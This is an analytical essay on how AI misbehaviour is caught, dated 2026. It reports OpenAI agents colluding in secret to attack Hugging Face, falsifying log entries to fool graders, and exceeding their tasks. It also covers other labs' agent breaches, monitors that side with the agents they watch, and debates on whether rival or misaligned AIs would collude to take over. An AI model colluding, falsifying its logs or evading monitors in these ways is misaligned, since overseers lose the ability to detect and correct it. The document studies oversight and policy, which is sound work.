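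None of the 700 attackers reported the others. If each had an independent 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance of all 700 staying silent would be 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand. So either the chance was much lower than 1% or the agents' silence was correlated. If each had a 0.1% chance, all 700 would stay silent about half the time even if they decided independently. The two explanations are hard to tell apart, but under either one, adding instances of these models is a poor way to get a warning.

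The agents did check each other in other ways, auditing shared tools, correcting false predictions and adopting digital signatures after one agent accidentally impersonated another. These checks protected their joint project but not Hugging Face. Competition for good scores didn't divide the agents either. Some accepted almost certain failure on their own task to gather information that might help the rest. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes this habit spread to channels it hadn't approved.

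Using more than one OpenAI model didn't produce a warning either. Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack alongside the research model. On 19 July, agents running a third OpenAI model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the software server. All three models came from the same company, so this is weak evidence of how a rival's model would have behaved.

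A model may still be able to police its own developer's agents. Nobody had asked these agents to watch for misconduct. In some of its products, OpenAI has a second model review risky actions before an agent carries them out. When OpenAI later ran this reviewer on transcripts from the attack, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. The results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself, but they suggest that a model assigned to check actions may catch some that it would go along with as a worker.

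Wijk and colleagues had far too much material for people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second GPT-5.6 Sol reviewer then wrote that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

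### How independent are the reports?

METR and Redwood wrote one report together, so they count as one source. OpenAI didn't pay for it, but it provided roughly $400,000 worth of free model use, chose the transcripts and could remove non-public information. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions beyond the removals noted in the report. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their findings.

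The larger limitation is the investigation's scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. They give the official start as 26 June, but virtually all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded the first message board, in May, and OpenAI's handling of the incident. The history of missed warnings therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's account, although the company says that the security firm CrowdStrike validated its key findings. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. That seems harsh, since OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but the terms did exclude the question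 of who should have caught the agents sooner.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to falsify an agent's actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the report by Wijk and colleagues, who found falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Perhaps the companies' graders and monitors use different records. The falsified entries were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. Still, anyone who plans to catch misaligned agents by reading their logs needs to know that the agents can't alter those logs.

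### The other incidents

In June 2026, OpenAI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. OpenAI knew about it in August but didn't report it to the government until September. The government depended on OpenAI to tell it what had happened, whereas Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and didn't have to wait to be told.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its agents had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If the earliest breach happened in April, it took at least three months to become public. The company's disclosure alone doesn't establish whether Anthropic or one of the organizations noticed first.

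In test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, malicious code from an agent reached a human maintainer, the person who decides which changes a software project accepts. The maintainer rejected it. This was one of the most effective checks of the year because it stopped the code before it became part of the project. It was also the simplest, since it required only a person with the authority to refuse the code, not a second AI or any knowledge of the agent's goals.

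| Incident | Who noticed, stopped or disclosed it | Independent of the developer? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' first message board | An OpenAI team | No | Seen within about two weeks of the first message |
| OpenAI agents take over the software server | OpenAI's monitoring | No | Alert after one day, full discovery after nine |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face's monitoring | Yes | Attackers locked out after about two days |
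| Identifying the attackers as OpenAI's agents | OpenAI, with evidence from Hugging Face | Partly | Nine days after the first break-in |
| Medicare portal | Known to OpenAI before it told the government | No | About two months until OpenAI knew, and another until it reported |
| Three organizations breached in Anthropic's tests | Disclosed by Anthropic | No | Up to three months or more until disclosure |
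| Malicious code in the UK institute's test runs | A human maintainer | Presumably | Before the project accepted the code |

Agents from Anthropic also submitted visa applications. An immigration office could reject a false or unauthorized application without knowing that an AI had written it. It would find it harder to tell that several applications came from the same source, because each would arrive as a separate case and the developer would hold the agents' instructions. As with Hugging Face, the developer is better placed to find the cause of what the outsider sees.

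These are mostly separate events. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI said incidents involving the UK institute and the testing company Irregular were unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face. But some of the behaviour recurs, and not only in OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of other companies' agents using improvised message boards.

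### One contractor, two rivals

Incidents with models from Meta and Google both arose in tests run by Irregular. The two companies compete and train their models separately, but Irregular had set up the environment both models worked in. A mistake in that environment could have given each model the same opportunity to misbehave. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence that rival models share a misaligned tendency than incidents in independently built environments would be.

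Suppose each test environment has a 5% chance of containing an opening, and both models would use one if they found it. With separate contractors, both models would get out 0.25% of the time. With one contractor and one shared environment, both would get out 5% of the time, or 20 times as often. However, the chance that at least one gets out would fall from 9.75% to 5%. A shared contractor therefore makes joint failures more likely but reduces the chance of any failure, as correlation did in the earlier calculations. It can also repair a fault for all its clients at once.

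A well-aligned agent should stay within its task even if a faulty environment lets it go further, so the two cases may have a shared cause in the tests and another in the models. Researchers could separate these causes by running both models in another contractor's environment, and other developers' models in Irregular's. If nearly every model misbehaves in Irregular's environment and few do elsewhere, the environment is probably the main cause.

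Developers that rely on the same contractor to detect misbehaviour can all miss the same problem. If Irregular missed some kind of behaviour in its monitoring, Meta and Google could each receive a clean result and take the other's as confirmation. An institution that buys from two developers would want to know whether the same people tested both models.

### The incidents nobody caught

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has a list of 44 cases in which a leading developer's agents faked results, escaped from a test or worked against what their users wanted. The list includes only cases that somebody caught, so it can't show what proportion of misbehaviour developers or outsiders catch.

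The known cases are also likely to be the conspicuous ones. OpenAI's agents drew attention in July partly because they had overloaded a server, and Hugging Face had its own security team and a reason to look. A system that slightly skewed benefit decisions might break nothing, and its victims might lack the records to prove they were harmed. The number of known incidents also depends partly on how hard people look. When OpenAI searched old training records after the attack, it found further cheating that nobody had dealt with at the time.

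Two independent observers can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. If developers find a incidents, outsiders find b, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

total = ab / m

In a hypothetical example, if the developers' list had 20 incidents, the outsiders' had 10, and 5 were on both, the estimated total would be about 40. The two groups together would know of 25, leaving about 15 that nobody had found. The formula assumes the two groups find incidents independently. If both tend to notice the same conspicuous cases, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Observers using the same monitoring model could have very similar lists and wrongly conclude they had found nearly everything.

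A more direct method is to plant a known number of harmless examples of misbehaviour and record who finds them. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its own controls work. Comparing developers with outsiders would require planting examples that both could find, without telling either where they were.

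## Could other AI systems contain a misaligned one?

Other AI systems could probably contain a misaligned one if they were close to it in ability, had defences ready and had no reason to join it. They would need to stop the misbehaviour as well as notice it. Hugging Face found OpenAI's agents within days and could shut them out by changing its own systems, but a more capable attacker might have had other ways in. Some writers therefore hope for a balance of power, in which several AI systems of similar ability, with different owners, can defend against any one that misbehaves.

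### The case for a balance of power

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made this argument in reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the scenario's pessimistic ending, a misaligned AI gains control of the world and in 2030 kills almost everyone with biological weapons and drones. Kokotajlo reposted Buterin's essay in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) and debated it with other researchers.

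Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet in the same scenario, people have cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters and sensors by then.

A disease outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average. Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. If each person would otherwise infect 15 others, they would now infect 0.83 on average, and the outbreak would die out.

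These factors multiply only if one attack can't defeat several defences or remove one of them entirely. If the tests missed a new pathogen, the reduction would be a factor of 6, so each infected person would infect 2.5 others and the outbreak would grow. Still, Buterin's argument doesn't require perfect defences, because a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position.

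He therefore thinks racing to build one dominant AI is dangerous, even with good intentions, because nobody could respond if it turned out to be misaligned. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the non-profit Foresight Institute, adds that a single organization would probably search its systems for flaws less thoroughly than a whole industry would. Rivals who feared that one project was about to take over might also attack it first. The institute's *Welcome New Players* argues that people can't count on judging every AI's goals precisely, and looks instead to how civilization already coordinates many different intelligences.

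*Multipolar AI is Underrated* concedes that having many powerful AIs creates a continuous risk that one will attempt a takeover, and gives more people access to dangerous technology. A reader's comment on the essay argues for having two superintelligent systems. People might be too weak to defeat either one, but if the two fought each other, human help could decide which won.

### Is attack easier than defence?

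Kokotajlo accepts that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in his scenario. But he points out that a country could survive the first attack and still lose. France, for example, might protect its power grid from hacking and then be defeated by an army of robots and drones built by the world's largest economies. He also thinks it's impractical for every potential target to defend itself against some threats. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because they can't put everyone in body armour.

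Defenders probably have their best long-term prospects in software, since they can search their own code for flaws before releasing it. Buterin expects this to eventually remove nearly all flaws from security-critical code. Some of his evidence is weak, such as a falling trend in bug rates taken from an AI research tool's survey. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a better example, seL4, which is the core of an operating system. It lets each component use only the memory and other resources for which it has explicit permission, and mathematical proofs confirm this separation. Autonomous systems that used seL4 withstood attacks in a challenge set by DARPA, the US military research agency.

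Recent events also suggest that AI can help defenders first. In June 2026, 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find such flaws by itself. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, notes that Anthropic's partners had been using the model to find and fix flaws before the model's public release. That head start depended on Anthropic choosing to offer it and on the model actually helping. If Mythos Preview had been the misaligned system, the partners would have been relying on the attacker to find their weaknesses.

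A defence can also be technically possible but not exist when people need it. Buterin proposes protecting people from manipulation with a personal AI that checks what other AIs tell them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that misaligned superintelligence would be fatal to humanity, asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots had encouraged.

By the time of the attack in *AI 2027*, AI systems would be designing most defensive technology. The alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that if the best of them were allied against people, they could fail to produce a crucial defence or produce a poor version. The researcher Tom Davidson suggests asking human experts and the AI separately for the 50 most promising defences. If the humans had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment. Kokotajlo doubts that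 this would settle the matter, because an AI could support many impressive projects and neglect the few that would stop it, and its overseers might never agree on whether that was suspicious. A rival with a trustworthy AI could build the missing defence without first proving that anyone had held it back.

Much of this debate concerns technology that doesn't exist. In an essay also published by Epoch AI, JS Denain and Anson Ho complain that predictions about advanced AI often lack serious analysis of how hard futuristic technology is to build. Their criticism applies equally to armies of killer robots and to Buterin's idea of a wearable device that prints and injects medicines as needed.

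### How far ahead is the leader?

Kokotajlo fears that aligned AIs six months behind a misaligned one would lose to it. He would be more optimistic if several US companies stayed within three months of the frontier even while AI was rapidly improving AI. But he expects the extra work of aligning a system to delay a careful company by more than three months. Davidson thinks a six-month gap would be acceptable, because building the physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years. They disagree largely about what the misaligned AI would need to take over. If it needed new factories, rivals would have far longer to catch up than if it needed only hacking and persuasion.

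Public data suggest that several developers are close together in capability. Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead then changed hands 17 times by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the longest lead since GPT-4's, at a little over three months.

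The leading model can change while the leading company stays the same. Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models begins with o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro, and OpenAI made all of them except Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some apparent changes in the lead may also be measurement error. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 and o1 scored 142.7, but their 90% confidence intervals overlap. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so even if the difference was real, it amounted to less than two months of progress.

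Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are further behind. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on the index. At the long-term trend of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. Both figures could be right if the best closed models had recently been improving faster than that trend. But Kokotajlo's six-month limit falls between the two figures, so it is unclear whether today's open models would meet it.

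The gap between open models and the most capable ones could be larger than it looks, because developers may have better models they haven't released. The July attack on Hugging Face involved mostly instances of an OpenAI research model that the public couldn't use. If a developer runs its best model internally for three months before release, someone defending with an open model four months behind the released ones is about seven months behind the developer. Two leading companies may both have unreleased models, so the gap between them needn't be larger than it looks, but neither can easily check.

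Automated AI research could widen the gap further. Buterin said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if every AI improves exponentially, their relative power stays the same, but if the growth rate itself rises, an AI with even a small lead pulls away. The worst case is a sudden breakthrough that lets one developer find all the other possible improvements before anyone else.

For example, if one developer is three months ahead when its AI triples the speed of its research, it will make what used to be nine months of progress by the time its rival reaches the same stage. The lead is still three months long, but the difference in ability has tripled. Epoch's public index has risen steadily since September 2024, which is some evidence against such an acceleration so far, but it can't rule one out inside a company.

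The number of competitors could also fall. Kokotajlo imagines the leading companies absorbing their rivals, forming partnerships with them or driving them out of business with better products. A country could therefore have a balance of power today and lose it before a dangerous system appeared.

### Would the systems cooperate against people?

A capable rival AI offers no protection if it joins the misaligned system. Lukas Finnveden thinks that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one to oppose them, would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and share the gains.

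The engineer Eric Drexler disputes the assumption that advanced AIs would inevitably collude. He made the case for question-answering systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He argues that people can create conditions in which collusion is a losing strategy even for a selfish superintelligence. Some systems would propose answers and others would compete to find faults in them. Each system would have its own goals and only the information it needed. A system considering a deceptive answer would have to expect that any of several critics might expose it.

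The table's first two columns give Drexler's conditions. The third applies them to rival companies' frontier systems, which he wasn't discussing.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Rival frontier systems |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Few |
| The plot can survive a defector | One defector ruins the plot | Depends on whether people believe the defector |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Different owners, overlapping data and methods |
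| Free communication | A few restricted channels | Hard to restrict on the open internet |
| Repeated decisions, visible actions | One-off decisions, limited visibility | Often repeated and partly visible |
| Shared knowledge of these conditions | Little shared knowledge | Probably a lot, from public text |

Rival frontier systems mostly fall on the side of this table where containment is less likely to work. In another interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of one to three top AIs, about ten "minds" would decide almost everything. Demski doubts that even hundreds of companies would solve the problem, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods and data. Drexler's argument therefore supports a carefully designed group of AIs much better than a balance of power between companies. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* assumes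 that someone can control what each system learns and sees, but nobody has that control over every company's agents.

The attack on Hugging Face fits his analysis, because nearly all the agents involved were instances of the same model and shared a message board. It is a good example of collusion under easy conditions, but weaker evidence about whether systems with different designs and opposed goals would collude.

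Having more AI systems, and more varied ones, can make a plot much less likely to succeed if one defector is enough to ruin it. Suppose each system has an independent 5% chance of warning people. A plot by three systems would stay secret 86% of the time, and a plot by twenty only 36%. If the twenty were so alike that they all made the same choice, their plot would stay secret 95% of the time.

Drexler's critics reply that capable systems would foresee the danger of betrayal and avoid it by bargaining. Systems with different goals could still reach a deal, since each may prefer a share of power to the risk of being shut down. They may not need to trust each other's promises either. Finnveden expects them to try to ensure that each keeps some bargaining power after the takeover. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes research by Andrew Critch and colleagues on programs that can read each other's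 code, which may let them cooperate where uncertainty would otherwise prevent it. The essay expresses the hope that such programs will help people make agreements, but misaligned AIs could use the same ability to check that none of them would defect. For now, though, the weights of a large model are much harder to interpret than ordinary code, and companies have reasons to hide them from competitors.

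People can also bargain with a misaligned AI. Davidson asks why it would make a deal only with other AIs when it could expose them to humans in return for a reward. He thinks human promises might be more credible, because people can make them through legal institutions they intend to keep, whereas the plotting AIs are planning to break the law. Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, thinks no such deal could be genuine, because people couldn't enforce it and the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them.

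How much people would have to offer an AI to defect depends on what it wants. Suppose three misaligned AIs have a 60% chance of taking over together and would divide the world's resources equally. If an AI values resources in proportion to their amount, joining the plot is worth 0.6 × 1/3, or 20% of the world's resources. People would have to offer more than that, even if the AI fully trusted them to keep their word. With twenty AIs and the same chance of success, the figure falls to 3%. An AI that wanted only a modest amount, which either side could easily provide, would do better to defect if it thought people were more than 60% likely to keep their word.

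Finnveden doubts that people would credibly offer a large share of future resources, even if that would prevent a takeover. Davidson replies that a few people could make a smaller offer, which might be enough for an AI with limited wants. He accepts, though, that superintelligent AIs may become better than people at pursuing deals. They also disagree about whether people could tell which AI was honest. Finnveden thinks they probably couldn't once AIs became capable enough, while Davidson thinks some evidence could stay simple, such as a record of an AI trying to copy its weights to an outside computer.

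The critics' case is stronger for future superintelligence than for current models. There is evidence that current models can cooperate, but not that they can negotiate and enforce a secret division of power. However, a balance of power matters most against very capable systems, and Drexler's conditions would be hardest to maintain for those systems.

### When could a rival succeed?

In the earlier calculation for two equally risky systems, adding the second reduced the risk only if an aligned system would stop a misaligned one more than half the time. To do that, the aligned system must be close enough in ability, face an attack that its defences can stop, and have an owner who lets it act in time. If each of these conditions has an 80% chance of being met, given that the ones before it are, the aligned system succeeds only 51% of the time, so adding a second system barely reduces the risk.

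Containment is most plausible when the misaligned system still needs things that other people control. An AI gradually stealing money and computing power would depend on banks, cloud providers and software with known weaknesses. Rival AIs a few months behind could trace the theft, repair the software and help the companies cut off access. They wouldn't have to match the misaligned system in every respect. Hugging Face reconstructed the July attack with GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai had released the month before.

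A rival AI is unlikely to contain a misaligned one if a single act does the harm, such as launching a weapon, or if the leading company is far ahead with a model that nobody outside it has seen. The rival may also fail because people protect the misaligned system. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the company that built the AI and the US government both trust it, so a rival that tried to shut it down would have to overcome the police and the army as well as the AI.

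## Is one national AI project safer than several?

One national AI project would probably take fewer gambles than several competing ones, but fewer people outside it could notice a gamble going wrong. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared the two arrangements in detail and think a single project would probably be worse overall, mainly because it would give too much power to too few people. They don't expect a single project to significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

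### What people have proposed

Forethought published Hadshar and Davidson's analysis, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, in 2024. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and "Western" here mostly means American. By centralizing, Hadshar and Davidson mean either merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leading one. A public stake in a company wouldn't count, nor would requiring a licence for every large training run, because several developers could still train frontier models.

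The best-known proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In 2024 it recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI (quoted in Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The commission also wanted to fund multiple leading AI and cloud companies, although the name suggests a single secret laboratory. The Manhattan Project is a poor precedent for merging rival companies because, although it absorbed Britain's earlier bomb programme, no American companies were competing to build a bomb.

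The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is more modest. It directs the Department of Energy to build a shared AI platform for scientific research, using government data and the national laboratories' supercomputers. It doesn't limit who may train frontier models.

In 2026 the debate turned to ownership. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares, which would give a public fund votes and board seats. Within days Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In August, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) proposed turning the two companies into public laboratories if investors abandon them.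 *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) goes further and proposes seizing the AI companies without compensation, using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The task force coordinates policy and has 120 days to write a report. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains that it will not operate as a research laboratory.

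| Proposal or programme | Main effect | Would only one developer remain? |
|---|---|---|
| The commission's 2024 programme | Government money for a race to AGI | Not by itself |
| Genesis Mission | A shared AI platform for science | No |
| Senator Sanders's bill | A public fund takes a large stake in the biggest AI firms | No |
| Trump's suggestion | The government takes stakes in AI firms | No |
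| Schneier and Sanders | OpenAI and Anthropic become public laboratories | No, private ones could continue |
| Ackerman | The government seizes the AI companies | Only if it then merged them |
| Super Intelligence Force | One task force coordinates federal AI policy | No |

Schneier and Sanders come closest to proposing a centralized project, because they hope cooperation will replace the companies' "dueling training runs". But they allow for other private laboratories, and the market collapse they describe hasn't happened. In November 2026 Anthropic was about to hold a public share offering that press reports expected to raise more than $100 billion. *AI #195*, an issue of the blogger Zvi's newsletter from that month, lists new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

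Public ownership could still be a step towards a single project. A fund with a large stake in each of three developers would have little reason to want them to compete, and it might push them to share methods or stop duplicating each other's work. The developers would remain formally separate, but their models could become more alike.

### Would one project stop the race?

A developer that fears losing to a rival has a reason to cut its safety work short. If the US had only one project, no American company could overtake it. Hadshar and Davidson agree that this is an advantage but expect it to be smaller than it looks, partly because teams inside one project could still race each other and regulation could slow a race between companies.

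So far there has been little regulation to slow it. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* found dozens of lawmakers promoting new proposals, but little indication that Congress would pass any. The November elections improved the odds. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto from Trump, who opposes binding rules, would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats will have 56 and at least 250, so even if they all voted in favour, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

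This makes it harder to assume, as Hadshar and Davidson do, that regulating several companies is "pretty feasible". But it isn't clearly an argument for a single project, because the same government would have to set up and run that project. Hadshar and Davidson point out that, for this reason, a government that would regulate several companies well is probably also more likely to run a single project well.

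Competition can also improve safety. Companies may scrutinize each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, or build safer products if customers can tell the difference. In the public comments on the analysis, one critic replied that little of this had happened, and that companies had published safety research with few direct applications while keeping the commercially useful parts to themselves. In 2025 the critic added that several companies had released models that plainly lied, and that customers, including the critic, had used them anyway because they were so capable. Davidson agreed that this was some evidence against relying on consumers. This weakness matters most for hidden misalignment, which customers wouldn't notice in everyday use.

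The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its companies' computing power in one project, it might build up a longer lead, and then have more time to slow down when its AI became dangerous. Hadshar and Davidson list several reasons why this might fail:

- China might centralize its own development in response, perhaps faster and more efficiently.
- A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less innovative.
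- China might try to hold the project back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from.
- A government that created the project to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

In Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), Clayton says that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first will help the country deal with the dangers. An official who believes this might think pausing is riskier than continuing.

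Commenters also disagreed about whether centralization would slow AI progress, which would give people more time to study AI. They debated the example of nuclear fusion, which is a weak precedent either way. One argued that fusion had many promising projects in the 1960s, but that progress became very slow after one faction won most of the funding. Another replied that fusion had needed better magnets and electronics, so the centralization was probably a result of the difficulty.

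### One body that can pause

When there are several developers, each may hesitate to stop because the others would carry on. The manager of a single project could order a halt.

Suppose evidence of a dangerous flaw appears, and each developer has an independent 70% chance of pausing. A single project would pause 70% of the time, but three companies would all pause only 34% of the time. The single project is therefore safer if any developer that continues can cause the disaster. However, at least one of the three companies would pause 97% of the time, and a company that stops training over a safety problem warns the government and the public. If the managers of a single project decided to continue, outsiders might never learn about the evidence.

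Companies also have financial reasons not to stop. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of which it can't cancel. A public project would have no shareholders to satisfy, but it could well face pressure from a president who had promised results.

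The same article proposes licensing the developers instead of merging them, and giving a public authority the legal power to halt their work. If that authority were as cautious as the manager of the single project, it would be just as likely to stop everyone, and the companies would still have separate models and separate experts. Davidson's critic thought this much control should also count as centralization, since one body would decide who could train what. But the difference matters for detecting misalignment. One body decides in both cases, but a licensing authority has evidence from several independently trained models rather than from a single developer.

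### Fewer sites to secure

A stolen model can run without its developer's monitoring or safeguards while keeping any flaws it has. Theft also shrinks a country's lead, which gives its developers a reason to hurry.

A single project would give attackers fewer security systems to test, and it would have more money and better access to government protection. But Hadshar and Davidson think it would also attract more serious attacks, and perhaps earlier ones. Some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a very large project could have more of these weaknesses than several small projects combined. They conclude that its weights would be harder to steal but more tempting to attackers, so the net effect is unclear. They are slightly more confident that a single project would keep the weights from terrorists and other weaker attackers than from China, which would have both the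 skill and a stronger motive to steal them.

One commenter on the analysis illustrated the risk with made-up numbers. An attacker might have a 50% chance of breaking into a single project, but only a 33% chance of breaking into each of three, because it would have to divide its efforts. If the three attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. For three projects to be as safe as one, each would have to cut its risk to about 21%.

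The earlier case, in which one failure is enough, seems to apply here because a thief needs only one copy. But the calculation assumes that all three models are equally worth stealing. If the least secure company were a year behind the others, a theft from it would do much less harm.

Hadshar and Davidson answer that the government could provide strong security for several companies, or require it of them. They admit they aren't security experts and list this among the main ways they could be wrong. The government doesn't seem to have done either yet. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, and says Congress could make the companies fix this before they train more powerful models. So security is probably the best argument for one project, at least until the companies have strong security.

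### Bad apples and good apples

The most direct objection to Hadshar and Davidson's analysis came from the critic in the comments, who compared AI development to drawing balls from an urn, where some balls are aligned AIs and others are misaligned. If one misaligned AI can cause a catastrophe, people should draw as few balls as possible and study each one carefully before drawing again. If each draw carries an independent 5% risk of disaster, five draws carry a 23% risk. The critic's argument doesn't assume that projects race each other, because five careful projects would still draw more balls than one.

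The argument depends more on the number of models than on the number of organizations training them. A national project that trained a new frontier model every six months would risk misalignment as often as two companies that each trained one a year. Merging the developers helps if the new project uses its monopoly to train models less often. Schneier and Sanders hope a public laboratory would do this, but a project meant to race China probably wouldn't.

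The critic also assumed that destroying is easier than protecting. People die easily, an AI might extort a few of them to gain control, and some new technologies, such as engineered pandemics, seem to favour the attacker. The critic didn't think it would help much if an aligned AI had a three-month head start on a misaligned one.

Davidson replied that one responsible company might be enough to protect everyone, and he named three things it could do to change the outcome. The critic then estimated how likely each one, if it happened, would be to meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe.

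| What one responsible company could do | Critic's estimate that it would meaningfully change the risk |
|---|---|
| Find and share a way to align AI that works for more capable systems | 75% |
| Show convincingly that standard training produces AI that seeks power | 30% |
| Develop safety practices that are also commercially viable | 20% |

These estimates are all conditional. The critic thought it unlikely that a company would hand a valuable alignment method to its competitors, so the 75% applies to an event that may never happen. Davidson thought sharing would fit many companies' stated missions. He also argued that a company could help other companies without sharing its method, for example by using its aligned AI to test theirs.

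They also disagreed about what evidence would do. Davidson thought proof that models scheme against their developers would make every project check for it. The critic answered that the evidence would probably be murky, and that if the government responded by stopping the other companies, that would be centralization again. The critic did become somewhat more optimistic during the exchange. Events since then support both of them a little. By September 2026, a departing Anthropic researcher's warning had caused alarm in Congress and a senator was investigating OpenAI's agents over the attack on Hugging Face, but Congress still hadn't passed a law.

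Davidson said he would prefer five projects, two of which had solved alignment, to one project with a 40% chance of having solved it. In the first case, three AIs are certainly misaligned, but two aligned ones can oppose them. In the second, there is a 60% chance that the only AI is misaligned, with nothing to oppose it. So the first case is safer if the two aligned projects could contain the other three, or get them shut down, more than 40% of the time. Someone who thinks the aligned projects would almost always fail should prefer the single project, even though it is probably misaligned.

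He thought the good apple argument was much stronger at the capability levels of the time and would remain so for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI was powerful enough to design world-ending weapons. In the 2025 exchange he said he had become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six. That seems more sensible than a general preference for either one project or many, because a second project provides the first independent comparison, while a sixth adds more risk and relatively little new information.

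### Who could expose a flaw?

The best argument against a single project is that it would remove most of the people who could find its mistakes. Anyone can report that a model behaves oddly, but only the few organizations that know how to train a frontier model can tell whether the developer's explanation is plausible. Hadshar and Davidson argue that without competitors, fewer people would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Their main concern is secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve a particular person while appearing to serve everyone. Detecting misalignment, where a model has a goal that nobody intended, would require the same experts.

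OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that rivals can test each other. In the summer of 2025, each company ran its own alignment tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their results that August. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 did about as well as Claude or better. OpenAI reported that the Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure, up to 70% of the time on one test. Each company also published results that made its competitor look good.

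The exercise was voluntary and covered models that people could already use, so it doesn't show that a company would let a rival inspect a dangerous model before release. Each company had developed its tests mainly on its own models, which makes the scores hard to compare. A national project could hire outside testers and give them more access than OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other. But after a few years without competitors, the project would have trouble finding testers who had recently trained a frontier model anywhere else.

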